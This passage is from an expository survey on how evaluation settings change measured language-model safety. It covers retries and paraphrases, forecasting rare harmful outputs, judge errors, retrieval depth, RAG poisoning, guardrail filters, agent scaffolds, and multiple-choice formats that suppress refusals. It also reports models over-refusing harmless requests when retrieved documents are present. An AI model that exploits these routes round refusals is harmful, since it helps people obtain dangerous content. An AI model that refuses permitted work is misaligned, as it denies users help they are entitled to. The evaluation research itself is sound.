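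The same experiments produced another reversal against GPT-4.1-mini, where one attack method had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but a higher rate by 15 attempts.

An average error of 1.66 points is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The true failure rates over 1,000 draws were all between 72% and 100%, which left limited room for error, and the method extrapolated only tenfold from the data. These results don't establish how well it works for plain requests to a model that rarely fails. The beta distribution also implies that every prompt eventually fails, so it cannot represent a request that a model will always refuse.

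Singh and Singh (2026) proved a more general limit in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. Counts from n draws per prompt determine the failure rate for up to n draws. Beyond n, different distributions of p can produce the same counts but different failure rates, and adding prompts does not distinguish between them. The three imaginary models are the simplest case, because one draw per prompt gives a failure rate of 1% for all of them.

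Without an assumption about how the chance of failure varies between prompts, the data give only wide limits. If a share q of prompts stays safe over 100 draws, the share that stays safe over 1,000 must lie between q<sup>10</sup> and q. A failure rate of 74% over 100 draws could therefore become anything from 74% to almost 100% over 1,000. Assuming a beta distribution narrows this to about 90%.

Singh and Singh checked how much this matters using public data with 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred maths and programming problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, depending on the model and the problem set. In one case, a beta-binomial forecast understated that share at least 85-fold, but the share was only about 0.2%, so even a forecast of zero would have been wrong by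 only 0.2 percentage points. Almost the whole share came from one problem out of 127. In a safety test, the same error would have made the model look very slightly more dangerous than it was.

All these methods also assume that each try is a new draw with an unchanged p. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) applied beta-binomial forecasting to harmful requests before Feng and colleagues did, and it states that this assumption excludes users who adapt after a refusal. The assumption fits a retry button that regenerates the answer, but not asking again in the same conversation, because the prompt then includes the earlier refusal.

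The chance of a harmful answer can also change when a request is reworded. *Estimating Tail Risks* used another model to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 0.15% with the worst paraphrase. At those rates, 100 attempts with that paraphrase would have a 14% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, compared with almost no chance for the original.

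### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer with millions of users faces a slightly different problem. Most users don't retry, but together they send a great many different queries, and a few of those may be far riskier than anything in the test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate how bad the worst ones will be. They call p the *elicitation probability* of a query, meaning the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their method works as follows:

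1. Collect a test set of perhaps 1,000 queries of the kind that users will send, and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score stretches out the very small probabilities so that differences between them become visible.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. For each, note what share of the test set scores at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share as a function of the score.
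5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many distributions, the upper end approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the upper end of the scores approaches one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

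The line means that −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10<sup>−4</sup>. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Reducing it by a third again gives about 2.7 for the riskiest query in 10,000, which is a p of 0.2%. The same reduction gives a p of 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. A test set of 1,000 queries with one answer each would very probably have shown no failures.

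The forecast also leads to an *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one of n different queries gets an unsafe answer when each is sent once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This is the earlier formula with a separate p for each query. If p were one in a million for each of a million queries a day, the model would give one unsafe answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day would be 63%.

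Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still roughly fifty-fold (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value fit.

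An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction is too crude for comparing two similar models, but it may be good enough for deciding whether a behaviour will appear once a month or thousands of times a day.

For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance, which is quick to calculate but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts of the highest p in that test were off by 17 percentage points on average, and three-quarters of the time they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%.

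*Estimating Tail Risks* describes a way to estimate p for any harmful answer from fewer answers. The method samples from a modified copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then corrects for the modification. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. This technique, *importance sampling*, can estimate a p of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary draws would contain no failure 95% of the time. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on most commercial models.

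The most important assumption is that future queries will resemble past ones. This held in the experiments of Jones and colleagues because they generated all the queries for a substance in the same way and then divided them into a test set and a simulated deployment. *Estimating Tail Risks* also reports accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but it divided its paraphrases at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both sets. Real users find new uses for a model, and people who want harmful answers change their approach when it fails. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest updating the forecast with live traffic. They also fit the line to only ten queries, so a different test set of the same size can give a noticeably different forecast.

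### Judges' mistakes accumulate too

A failure rate over n draws gives the judge n chances to make a mistake. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old model, at temperature 0.8. With one answer per request, the failure rate was 0% according to all three of their judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model with stricter instructions. An author who informally looked through the answers estimated the rate at about 42%.

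Some of the 100 answers were incoherent text that merely contained words from the request. The first check marks the whole request as a failure if even one such answer lacks a refusal phrase. The stricter figures still suggest that a single draw missed real failures, but they are rough because they come from only 50 requests with no formal human grading.

A judge's false alarms add up over repeated draws in the same way as the model's own failures. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of safe answers, and its mistakes are independent, a prompt with no unsafe answers gets at least one false alarm in n draws with probability 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. A judge with f = 1% would look excellent when checked on single answers, but Nguyen and colleagues calculate that it would wrongly mark 39.5% of prompts as failures over 50 draws. At 100 draws, it would be 63%.

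The largest studies need extremely accurate judges. *Estimating Tail Risks* found that 17.9% of requests to Olmo 3 7B drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 50,000 could produce that figure even if every answer were safe. In Broadwater and Broadwater's test of Gemma, a false alarm rate of one in about 2,900 answers would account for all 290 failing prompts. Their judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 sampled answers.

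These calculations give the worst case, because they assume the mistakes are spread evenly across prompts. Judges tend to misjudge particular kinds of answer, such as a refusal that first repeats the request in detail. If the mistakes cluster on a few prompts, they accumulate more slowly, just as the model's own failures do. An evaluator can't know how much they cluster without checking the judge's verdicts.

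Missed failures matter less as n grows. Over 100 draws, a judge that misses a quarter of unsafe answers lowers the measured failure rate from 63% to 53% for a prompt with a p of 1%. It hardly changes the rate for a prompt with a p of 10%, because about ten of the answers are unsafe and the judge needs to catch only one.

False alarms are easy to check for, because one unsafe answer is enough to confirm a prompt's flag. For each of Gemma's 290 flagged prompts, a person could read the flagged answers until one proved unsafe, which would be much less work than grading all 854,100 answers.

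Nguyen and colleagues also found that the number of attempts can affect which attack looks stronger, even with the same judge. Against the model Vicuna 7B, an attack method based on rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers per request, while one called DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one answer per request. When the researchers allowed each method at most five answers, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. They had also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Still, comparing 25 attempts with one was clearly an unfair way to rank the methods.

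## The number of documents retrieved

Unlike retries, retrieval-augmented generation changes the prompt by adding passages to it. The number of passages, or cutoff k, is called the *retrieval depth*. Most safety tests run at a depth of 0, with no documents.

### From no documents to five

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) sent 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A standard keyword search program retrieved the paragraphs from a collection of about 20 million. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

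When Llama-3-8B was given documents retrieved from an encyclopedia, its share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 answers to more than 500. The number of risk categories with unsafe answers rose from seven to all 16. Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with documents.

Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, for instance about famous malware. The researchers had two models look for it and corrected the false alarms by hand. Only 5.3% of the sets of five paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for six of the models. "Safe" means that none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer.

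| Model | No documents | Five safe documents | Five documents, at least one dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Dangerous documents do a lot of damage when retrieved, but they are retrieved so rarely that 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with safe documents. For example, Llama-3-8B had no documents when it refused a user's request for a guide to escaping the police in a car chase. It wrote the guide after the search program supplied five harmless paragraphs, including one about Spitfire pilots. Most of the tips came from its training, but its recommendation to use a GPS tracker came from a paragraph about the trackers that police attach to fleeing cars.

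An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses bare questions, carries over poorly to prompts that require a model to work from sources. This is a guess, and their experiment changed the instructions as well as adding documents. They instructed the model to use only its own knowledge when it had no documents, and only the documents when it had them. A third version allowed both and gave nearly the same rates as the documents-only prompt, so the exact wording probably matters less than the documents do.

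Gemma-7B looks like an exception only because it was bad at the task. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%. A model that can't find information in its documents will pass a refusal test whether or not it is safe.

All of these models are old (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o date from 2024), so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current systems.

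### One document or ten

An and colleagues also varied the number of documents, nearly all of them safe. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour substantially, and more documents tended to produce more unsafe answers.

*Safety Devolution in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) concludes, by contrast, that the presence of retrieved text does the harm, regardless of the amount. The study used three Wikipedia search agents built on the small model LLaMA3.2-3B. The first retrieved one document with a single query, the second retrieved ten documents in each of four rounds, and the third did the same as the second with better-written queries. On two tests of harmful requests and two of social bias, retrieving one document lowered both the refusal rate and the safety or bias score. Retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds lowered them only slightly further.

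That is a strong conclusion to draw from one model with 3 billion parameters. The number of documents and the number of search rounds changed together, so a test of either alone might look different. The deeper agent was also worse at finding the right documents. On a separate fact-checking dataset, its recall was 16.8%, against 26.7% for the agent with one document, so some of the extra text may have been beside the point. On the other hand, better queries raised recall to 49.7% without making the agent less safe. (How well an agent finds evidence for checking facts is only a rough guide to what it finds for a harmful request.)

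Both groups found a clear change with the first document and disagree only about how much the later ones add. Neither experiment can settle this, because a larger k also makes the prompt longer, brings in documents that are usually less relevant than the first few, and raises the chance that one of them contains a dangerous answer.

### Which documents, not only how many

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated some of these changes in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by choosing the documents themselves. They asked each model 346 harmful questions with answers in Wikipedia under four conditions: with no documents, with one document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that didn't contain it, and with random harmless documents. A judge compared each reply with a reference answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly, so lower is generally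 safer.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | On-topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

One document with the answer did far more harm than on-topic or random documents without it, even though those conditions nearly always had three documents. Three safety classifiers also voted on whether each reply was harmful, and the same conditions ranked highest and lowest. For every model, the document with the answer led to harmful replies most often, and random documents did so least often.

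The random documents are the best evidence that length alone isn't the cause, because a few articles about gardening or birds didn't weaken a model's refusals. But the lengths were not matched. For the one question whose documents the paper describes in full, the random documents were about 8,300 characters long and the on-topic ones about 33,900. The result rules out harm from a moderate amount of irrelevant text, but four times as much could still weaken refusals.

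The replies to random documents were also safe because the prompt told the models to use only the documents, and the models often answered that the documents didn't cover the question. When asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 refused on safety grounds if it had no documents, but with random ones it said that the documents were about gardening. This protection fails when a model ignores the instruction, as some do. When An and colleagues gave models random documents with harmless questions, Llama-3-8B answered 0.3% of the questions correctly from its own knowledge, while Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8%.

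*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gives more direct evidence about relevance. The researchers paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages and had eight open models fetch one page before answering. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Page that the model fetched | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Off-topic | 1.72 |
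| On-topic, arguing against the harmful act | 2.25 |
| On-topic, neutral | 2.71 |
| On-topic, helpful for the harmful act | 2.91 |

An off-topic page made no real difference, even though the model received the same instruction to fetch it and answer from it. This is evidence against the idea that retrieved text is harmful merely by being there. On-topic pages made the answers worse even when they contained warnings, probably because they bring up the subject and the model then supplies the harmful details from its training. When the researchers masked the topic's keywords in those pages, the models went back to refusing.

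The effect was much smaller in most of the commercial models. Pages of warnings raised average harmfulness by 0.45 points in the open models but by less than 0.1 in GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a larger rise than the open models, at 0.61 points.

On-topic documents without an answer therefore clearly raised the risk in two studies, but for few of the models in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Differences in the questions may explain this. Questions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* require particular facts, which a model can't provide if it never learned them, even if it doesn't refuse. An and colleagues also included requests such as a misleading political speech, which a model can write without any facts from the documents. The studies also define a safe document differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept an on-topic set only if a judge found that it didn't even partly answer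 the question.

### What a test at one depth measures

These results suggest a simple way to break down the unsafe-response rate at depth k:

$$r_k = (1-a_k)\,s_k + a_k\,u_k.$$

Here a<sub>k</sub> is the chance that the k documents include a dangerous answer, s<sub>k</sub> is the unsafe-response rate when they don't, and u<sub>k</sub> is the rate when they do. For Llama-3-8B with 5 documents retrieved, the Wikipedia test gives a = 5.3%, s = 7.9% and u = 31.5%, which combine to the measured overall rate of 9.2%.

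To see how the number of documents retrieved might matter, suppose that s and u stay the same from the first document onwards, and that each document is equally likely to be dangerous, independently of the rest. Only the rows for 0 and 5 documents in this table are measurements.

| Documents | Chance of a dangerous one | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 9.2% |
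| 10 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 20 | 19.6% | 12.5% |

The first document accounts for most of the rise, and the next nine add about two points. An experimenter with a few hundred prompts could easily miss those two points and report that depth doesn't matter, while one with 5,000 prompts would see a steady increase. So both findings about depth could be right. The real increase is probably slower than in the table, since documents further down the ranking are less likely to answer the question and dangerous ones cluster on a few topics.

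A test at a depth of 5 can show that a model is less safe with five documents than with none. It can't provide the rate at 3 or 20, because all three quantities may change. The result also doesn't carry over to another collection at the same depth. A bank's product manuals contain little about explosives, so a search for explosives would return documents similar to those in the random condition. The same search in a chemistry library would return documents much closer to the one with the answer.

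Retrieving more documents carries an extra risk when outsiders can edit the collection. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) planted false documents and found that retrieving five documents instead of two raised the chance of including a planted one by about nine percentage points.

The safety ranking of two models can also change between depth 0 and depth 5. Llama-3-8B was safer than Llama-3-70B without documents and slightly less safe with them. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Qwen-2.5-7B gave the third-fewest harmful replies of the five models without documents, but the most with on-topic documents. Most of the other models kept roughly the same rank, so a test without documents still helps somewhat in choosing a model.

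The number of documents retrieved also affects deliberate attacks. An and colleagues used an automatic method to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B comply with a harmful question when added to it. Strings that worked without documents mostly failed once documents were added to the prompt. Strings developed with five documents worked best when the test also used five. A red team (testers who play the attacker) that uses a different number of documents than the product retrieves could therefore conclude that the product resists attacks that would succeed against it.

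In some products, the model decides whether to search, so the developer doesn't fix the number of documents retrieved. Nawal and colleagues gave eleven models a search tool and a set of harmful requests. Ten ran a search on at least 5% of the requests, and six on at least 26.7%. When a model refuses a request before searching, it retrieves no documents, whatever the settings are. An evaluator who puts documents into every prompt will overstate the risk of such a product.

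### Safety filters that read the documents

Many products run a filter on the user's question, the model's answer, or both. If the filter receives the whole prompt, the retrieved documents are part of its input and can change its result.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as filters: three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open GPT-oss models. Each filter judged 6,795 harmful questions alone and then with five Wikipedia documents attached. Adding the documents flipped the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and in 24% for Llama Guard 4, the newest Llama Guard. It also raised the share of harmful questions passed as safe by 7.3 percentage points on average. When the filters judged answers instead, 8.4% of verdicts flipped, although the answers were identical with and without the documents.

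The number of documents made little difference here. GPT-oss-20B flipped on 12.4% of answers with one document and 15.5% with eight, then slightly fewer with ten. The rates for the other filters rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Swapping the retrieved documents for random ones reduced flips on answers by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five filters, but the effect on questions varied in direction. The documents' relevance therefore matters less to these filters than to the models that write the answers.

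Telling the filter to ignore the documents helped a little, and so did giving GPT-oss-120B more time to reason. A simpler remedy is to send the filter only the question and the answer, so that its verdict on a given answer can't depend on k. The answer itself can still depend on k, but She and colleagues held it fixed, so their figures don't include that part of the effect.

Filtering the answers removes most of the harm from retrieval. Nawal and colleagues found that with Llama Guard 3, 5.1% of answers were still harmful when the model had fetched a page, compared with 3.6% when it hadn't. But the filter also wrongly blocked between 21% and 25% of harmless answers, which few products could tolerate. Filtering the pages themselves worked badly, as the same filter flagged only 39.4% of the pages that were directly helpful for a harmful act.

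### Refusals of harmless requests

Retrieved documents can also make a model refuse a harmless question. For example, a historian who asks for a summary of a massacre has to supply texts that describe it. Two studies measured how these refusals change with the number of documents retrieved and got opposite results.

In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) combined harmless questions with sets of three, five or seven documents, some of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions overall, but seldom refused when all the documents were harmless. For a given mix of harmful and harmless documents, going from three to seven increased refusals by roughly 20% to 25%. The older Qwen1.5-7B refused only 4.7% of the questions. Llama's 53.4% may be partly an artefact, because the prompt restricted the model to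 information from the documents and the judge counted as a refusal any statement that the question couldn't be answered.

*COVER* (Sullutrone, Vigliermo and colleagues, 2025) used Islamic and Jewish religious texts, which discuss subjects such as warfare in passing. It tested sets of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 passages, keeping only those in which a safety filter had flagged at least one passage. Models generally refused less often as the number of passages grew. For any given number of passages, though, they refused more often when more of the passages were flagged.

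The explanation is probably dilution. *COVER* split a fixed budget of 3,328 tokens among the passages, so the flagged passage could fill the whole budget at a depth of 1 but had at most 166 tokens at a depth of 20, where the other 19 passages might be harmless. In the study by Maskey and colleagues, the number of harmful documents grew with the total. A typical product adds mostly harmless passages of constant size, so it falls between the two designs.

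A lower refusal rate among flagged sets doesn't mean fewer refusals overall, because a larger k also puts a flagged passage into more prompts:

$$\text{share of questions refused} = \text{share with a flagged passage} \times \text{refusal rate among those},$$

if the model answers everything else. In *COVER*, the Islamic collection supplied 60 such questions at a depth of 1 and 1,556 at a depth of 20. If both came from the same pool of questions, the refusal rate would have to fall by a factor of 26 just to keep the total level.

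*COVER* also counted a question as refused if any of five sampled answers was a refusal, so a user who receives one answer would see fewer refusals. Refusal rates varied greatly by task, too. With one passage, models refused 12% of questions on average when they had to answer from the text, but some models refused every request to translate it.

A dangerous document thus makes a model more likely to help with a harmful request and, at least for Llama 3.1, also more likely to refuse a harmless one. An evaluator who sends only harmful questions will miss the unnecessary refusals.

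### Accuracy with more documents

Developers add documents to get better answers, and up to a point this works. In tests by Yu and colleagues, access to Wikipedia raised LLaMA3.2-3B's accuracy score from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5, but the same kind of access also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. A developer who tunes k on accuracy alone would miss the drop in refusals.

Extra documents can also make answers less accurate. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the total length and the position of the relevant information constant. The questions required combining facts from several places. For most models, performance fell by up to 20% as the number of documents grew, but Qwen2's performance stayed steady.

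The loss is greater when the added documents displace useful ones. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran their five models on 1,000 harmless questions from an existing benchmark. The models were right 82% to 92% of the time when given only the text that contained the answer, 20% to 33% when the prompt mixed a limited amount of that text with distracting passages, and 4% to 10% without any documents.

Recall at k can't show these losses. In a medical or legal product, where a wrong answer can do as much damage as a failure to refuse, the developer has to grade the answers at each retrieval depth being considered.

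## Agent scaffolds and question format

A scaffold changes how many times the surrounding program calls the model and what it passes along each time. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, first posted in March 2026 and revised in October) compared three scaffolds with plain access to the model. Only one lowered the average safety score by much, and a good part of that 7.3-point loss came from the scaffold changing the test questions.

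### One question, four ways of asking it

Gringras took 2,617 items from existing benchmarks for four properties.

| Property | Items | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (BBQ) | 800 | Naming a person only if the passage says who did it, and otherwise answering "unknown" |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 817 | Choosing the true answer over a popular misconception |
| Over-refusal (XSTest and OR-Bench) | 500 | Answering 375 harmless requests that sound dangerous and refusing 125 harmful ones |
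| Sycophancy | 500 | Not siding with a user who has just stated an opinion |

He ran them on six leading models of early 2026: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. With direct access, the model gets the question and answers it in one call.

In the *ReAct* scaffold (short for reasoning and acting), the model writes down a thought, can call a tool, and reads the result, repeating the cycle up to five times. The tools are a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the question itself, so they provide no outside information. In the *multi-agent* scaffold, the model answers, a second copy with different instructions critiques the answer for bias, flattery and factual errors, and the first copy may revise it once. In *map-reduce*, the model first splits the task into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, then answer one sub-question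 each without seeing the original task, and a final call combines their answers.

The items on bias, truthfulness and sycophancy were multiple-choice, and a program read the chosen letter. Gemini 3 Flash judged the free-text answers on over-refusal. The design included 62,808 answers, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. The largest exclusion was 2,000 sycophancy answers that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

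Gringras also *preregistered* the study by publishing his hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, so that he couldn't pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The paper lists several departures from this plan, including a different main statistical model and the late addition of Mistral.

### Testing for no difference

An ordinary significance test can't establish that a scaffold is harmless. Suppose a model gives 90 safe answers out of 100 with direct access and 88 out of 100 with a scaffold. The difference is not significant, but the sample is so small that the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 5.

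An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin in both directions. Gringras preregistered a margin of ±2 percentage points. The table shows the wider 95% intervals.

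| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from direct access | 95% interval | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 75.9% | | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 | 133 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 | 119 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 | 14 |

ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds pass the equivalence test, although their losses are statistically significant, since neither interval includes zero. Both results can hold because the losses are probably real but smaller than the equivalence margin.

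A 2-point margin suits some properties better than others. It seems reasonable for a bias score around 90%, but if a model complies with 1% of dangerous requests, a rise of 1.9 points would nearly triple that rate and still count as equivalent.

The *number needed to harm* comes from medicine, where it is the number of patients who must take a drug for one more of them to suffer a side effect. Here it is the number of questions sent through the scaffold for each additional unsafe answer:

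$$\text{number needed to harm} = \frac{1}{|\text{safe rate with scaffold} - \text{safe rate with direct access}|}.$$

For map-reduce this is 1/0.073, or about 14. The number is easier to understand than an odds ratio, but when the effect is small it looks more exact than it is. For ReAct, the interval runs from about 83 to 500. The number also reflects only the net change. On a control test of factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed the verdict on 30.9% of items, but the average moved by less than a point because gains and losses cancelled out.

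Gains on some benchmarks also cancel out losses on others. The next table shows the change from direct access in percentage points, averaged over models. An asterisk marks results that pass the equivalence test.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Truthfulness | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Over-refusal | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |

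Only four of the twelve comparisons pass. The multi-agent scaffold is "equivalent" to direct access mainly because it made models do worse on bias and better on truthfulness, which offset each other in the aggregate. A different mix of items would have changed the result. Gringras himself calls this aggregate result misleading in a blog post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The evidence that ReAct is equivalent to direct access is stronger, since it passes on three of the four benchmarks.

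With the critic, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that say who did it, but rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%, on passages that leave it open. This suggests that the critic made models too cautious to name anyone, rather than more prejudiced. Map-reduce improved scores on over-refusal, but three-quarters of those items are harmless, so a scaffold that makes a model comply with more requests of every kind will score better. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of the harmful requests with direct access and 83.2% under map-reduce.

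### Where the answer options went

To find out why map-reduce did so badly, Gringras recorded what the program sent to three of the models at each step. Lettered answer options appeared in half of the 150 tasks that went into the splitting step, but in only eight of the 423 prompts that reached the workers. The model had turned multiple-choice questions into several open ones, and the options appeared again only in the final call, alongside the workers' answers.

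When the right answer to a question is "unknown", a worker that never sees that option may name somebody instead. DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on such questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9%.

Gringras then built a version that copied the options into every worker's prompt and told the worker to consider them. He ran it on 200 of the bias and truthfulness items.

| Model | Safe, direct | Safe, map-reduce | Safe, options restored | Share of loss recovered |
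|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. Workers also lose whatever else the splitting step leaves out, such as part of the passage, which could explain some of the remaining losses. The added instruction may have helped on its own.

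A small side test suggests that the problem comes from this version of map-reduce rather than from splitting itself. On 50 bias items with DeepSeek, Gringras's scaffold lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a map-reduce chain built with the commercial framework LangChain, whose workers also see the original question, lowered it by 4.

### The same items as multiple-choice and open questions

The missing options led Gringras to test the effect of question format directly. He wrote each of 220 items as both a multiple-choice question and an open question, and gave both versions to five of the models. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers. The last two rows are controls that test knowledge, and MMLU is a general exam.

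| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Bias | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

On the safety items, question format shifted the score by about 5 to 20 points, far more than ReAct or the critic did on average. It also changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 did best on multiple-choice questions, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus, but Opus led 75.0% to 60.0% on open-ended ones.

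The experiment can't establish that models behave more safely when they answer in their own words, because the grading changed along with the format. A program checked the multiple-choice letters against an answer key, while a language model graded the written answers using separate instructions for each benchmark. If that model grades sycophancy leniently, some of the 19.6 points come from the grading rather than from a change in behavior.

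The controls are weak evidence against a lenient judge. A judge that was lenient about everything should have raised the MMLU score too, but it fell. However, producing a right answer is harder than recognising one, which could have lowered the score enough to hide some leniency. A judge can also be strict about facts but lenient about opinions. The control on AI facts used only ten items, so its true difference could be anywhere from −16 to +15 points. As Gringras notes, a stronger check would be to have people grade the open answers without knowing the model or condition.

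The figures also changed in the revision. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, written before it, gives a bias score of 83.0% for multiple-choice questions and a difference of 16.2 points between the two formats. The score for open questions is the same in both versions, so the change in the multiple-choice score removed more than two-thirds of the original difference.

Open questions score higher than multiple-choice ones, yet map-reduce, which turns multiple-choice questions into open ones, scores lower. This is probably because map-reduce changes the format only partly. The workers answer openly without seeing the choices, but the final call still has to choose a letter based on their answers. The blog post treats the whole scaffold effect as a format effect. The revised paper says more cautiously that its comparisons can't separate scaffold effects from format effects.

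Question format can also change whether a model refuses a dangerous question. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the options and put each question to Llama-3.1-8B ten times and to Qwen3-8B eight times. Llama in particular refused a substantial share. When they restored the options and asked for a letter, both models almost always gave one, even for questions that Llama had refused in most of its ten open answers. Llama chose the correct letter on those questions about as often as on the ones it had never refused.

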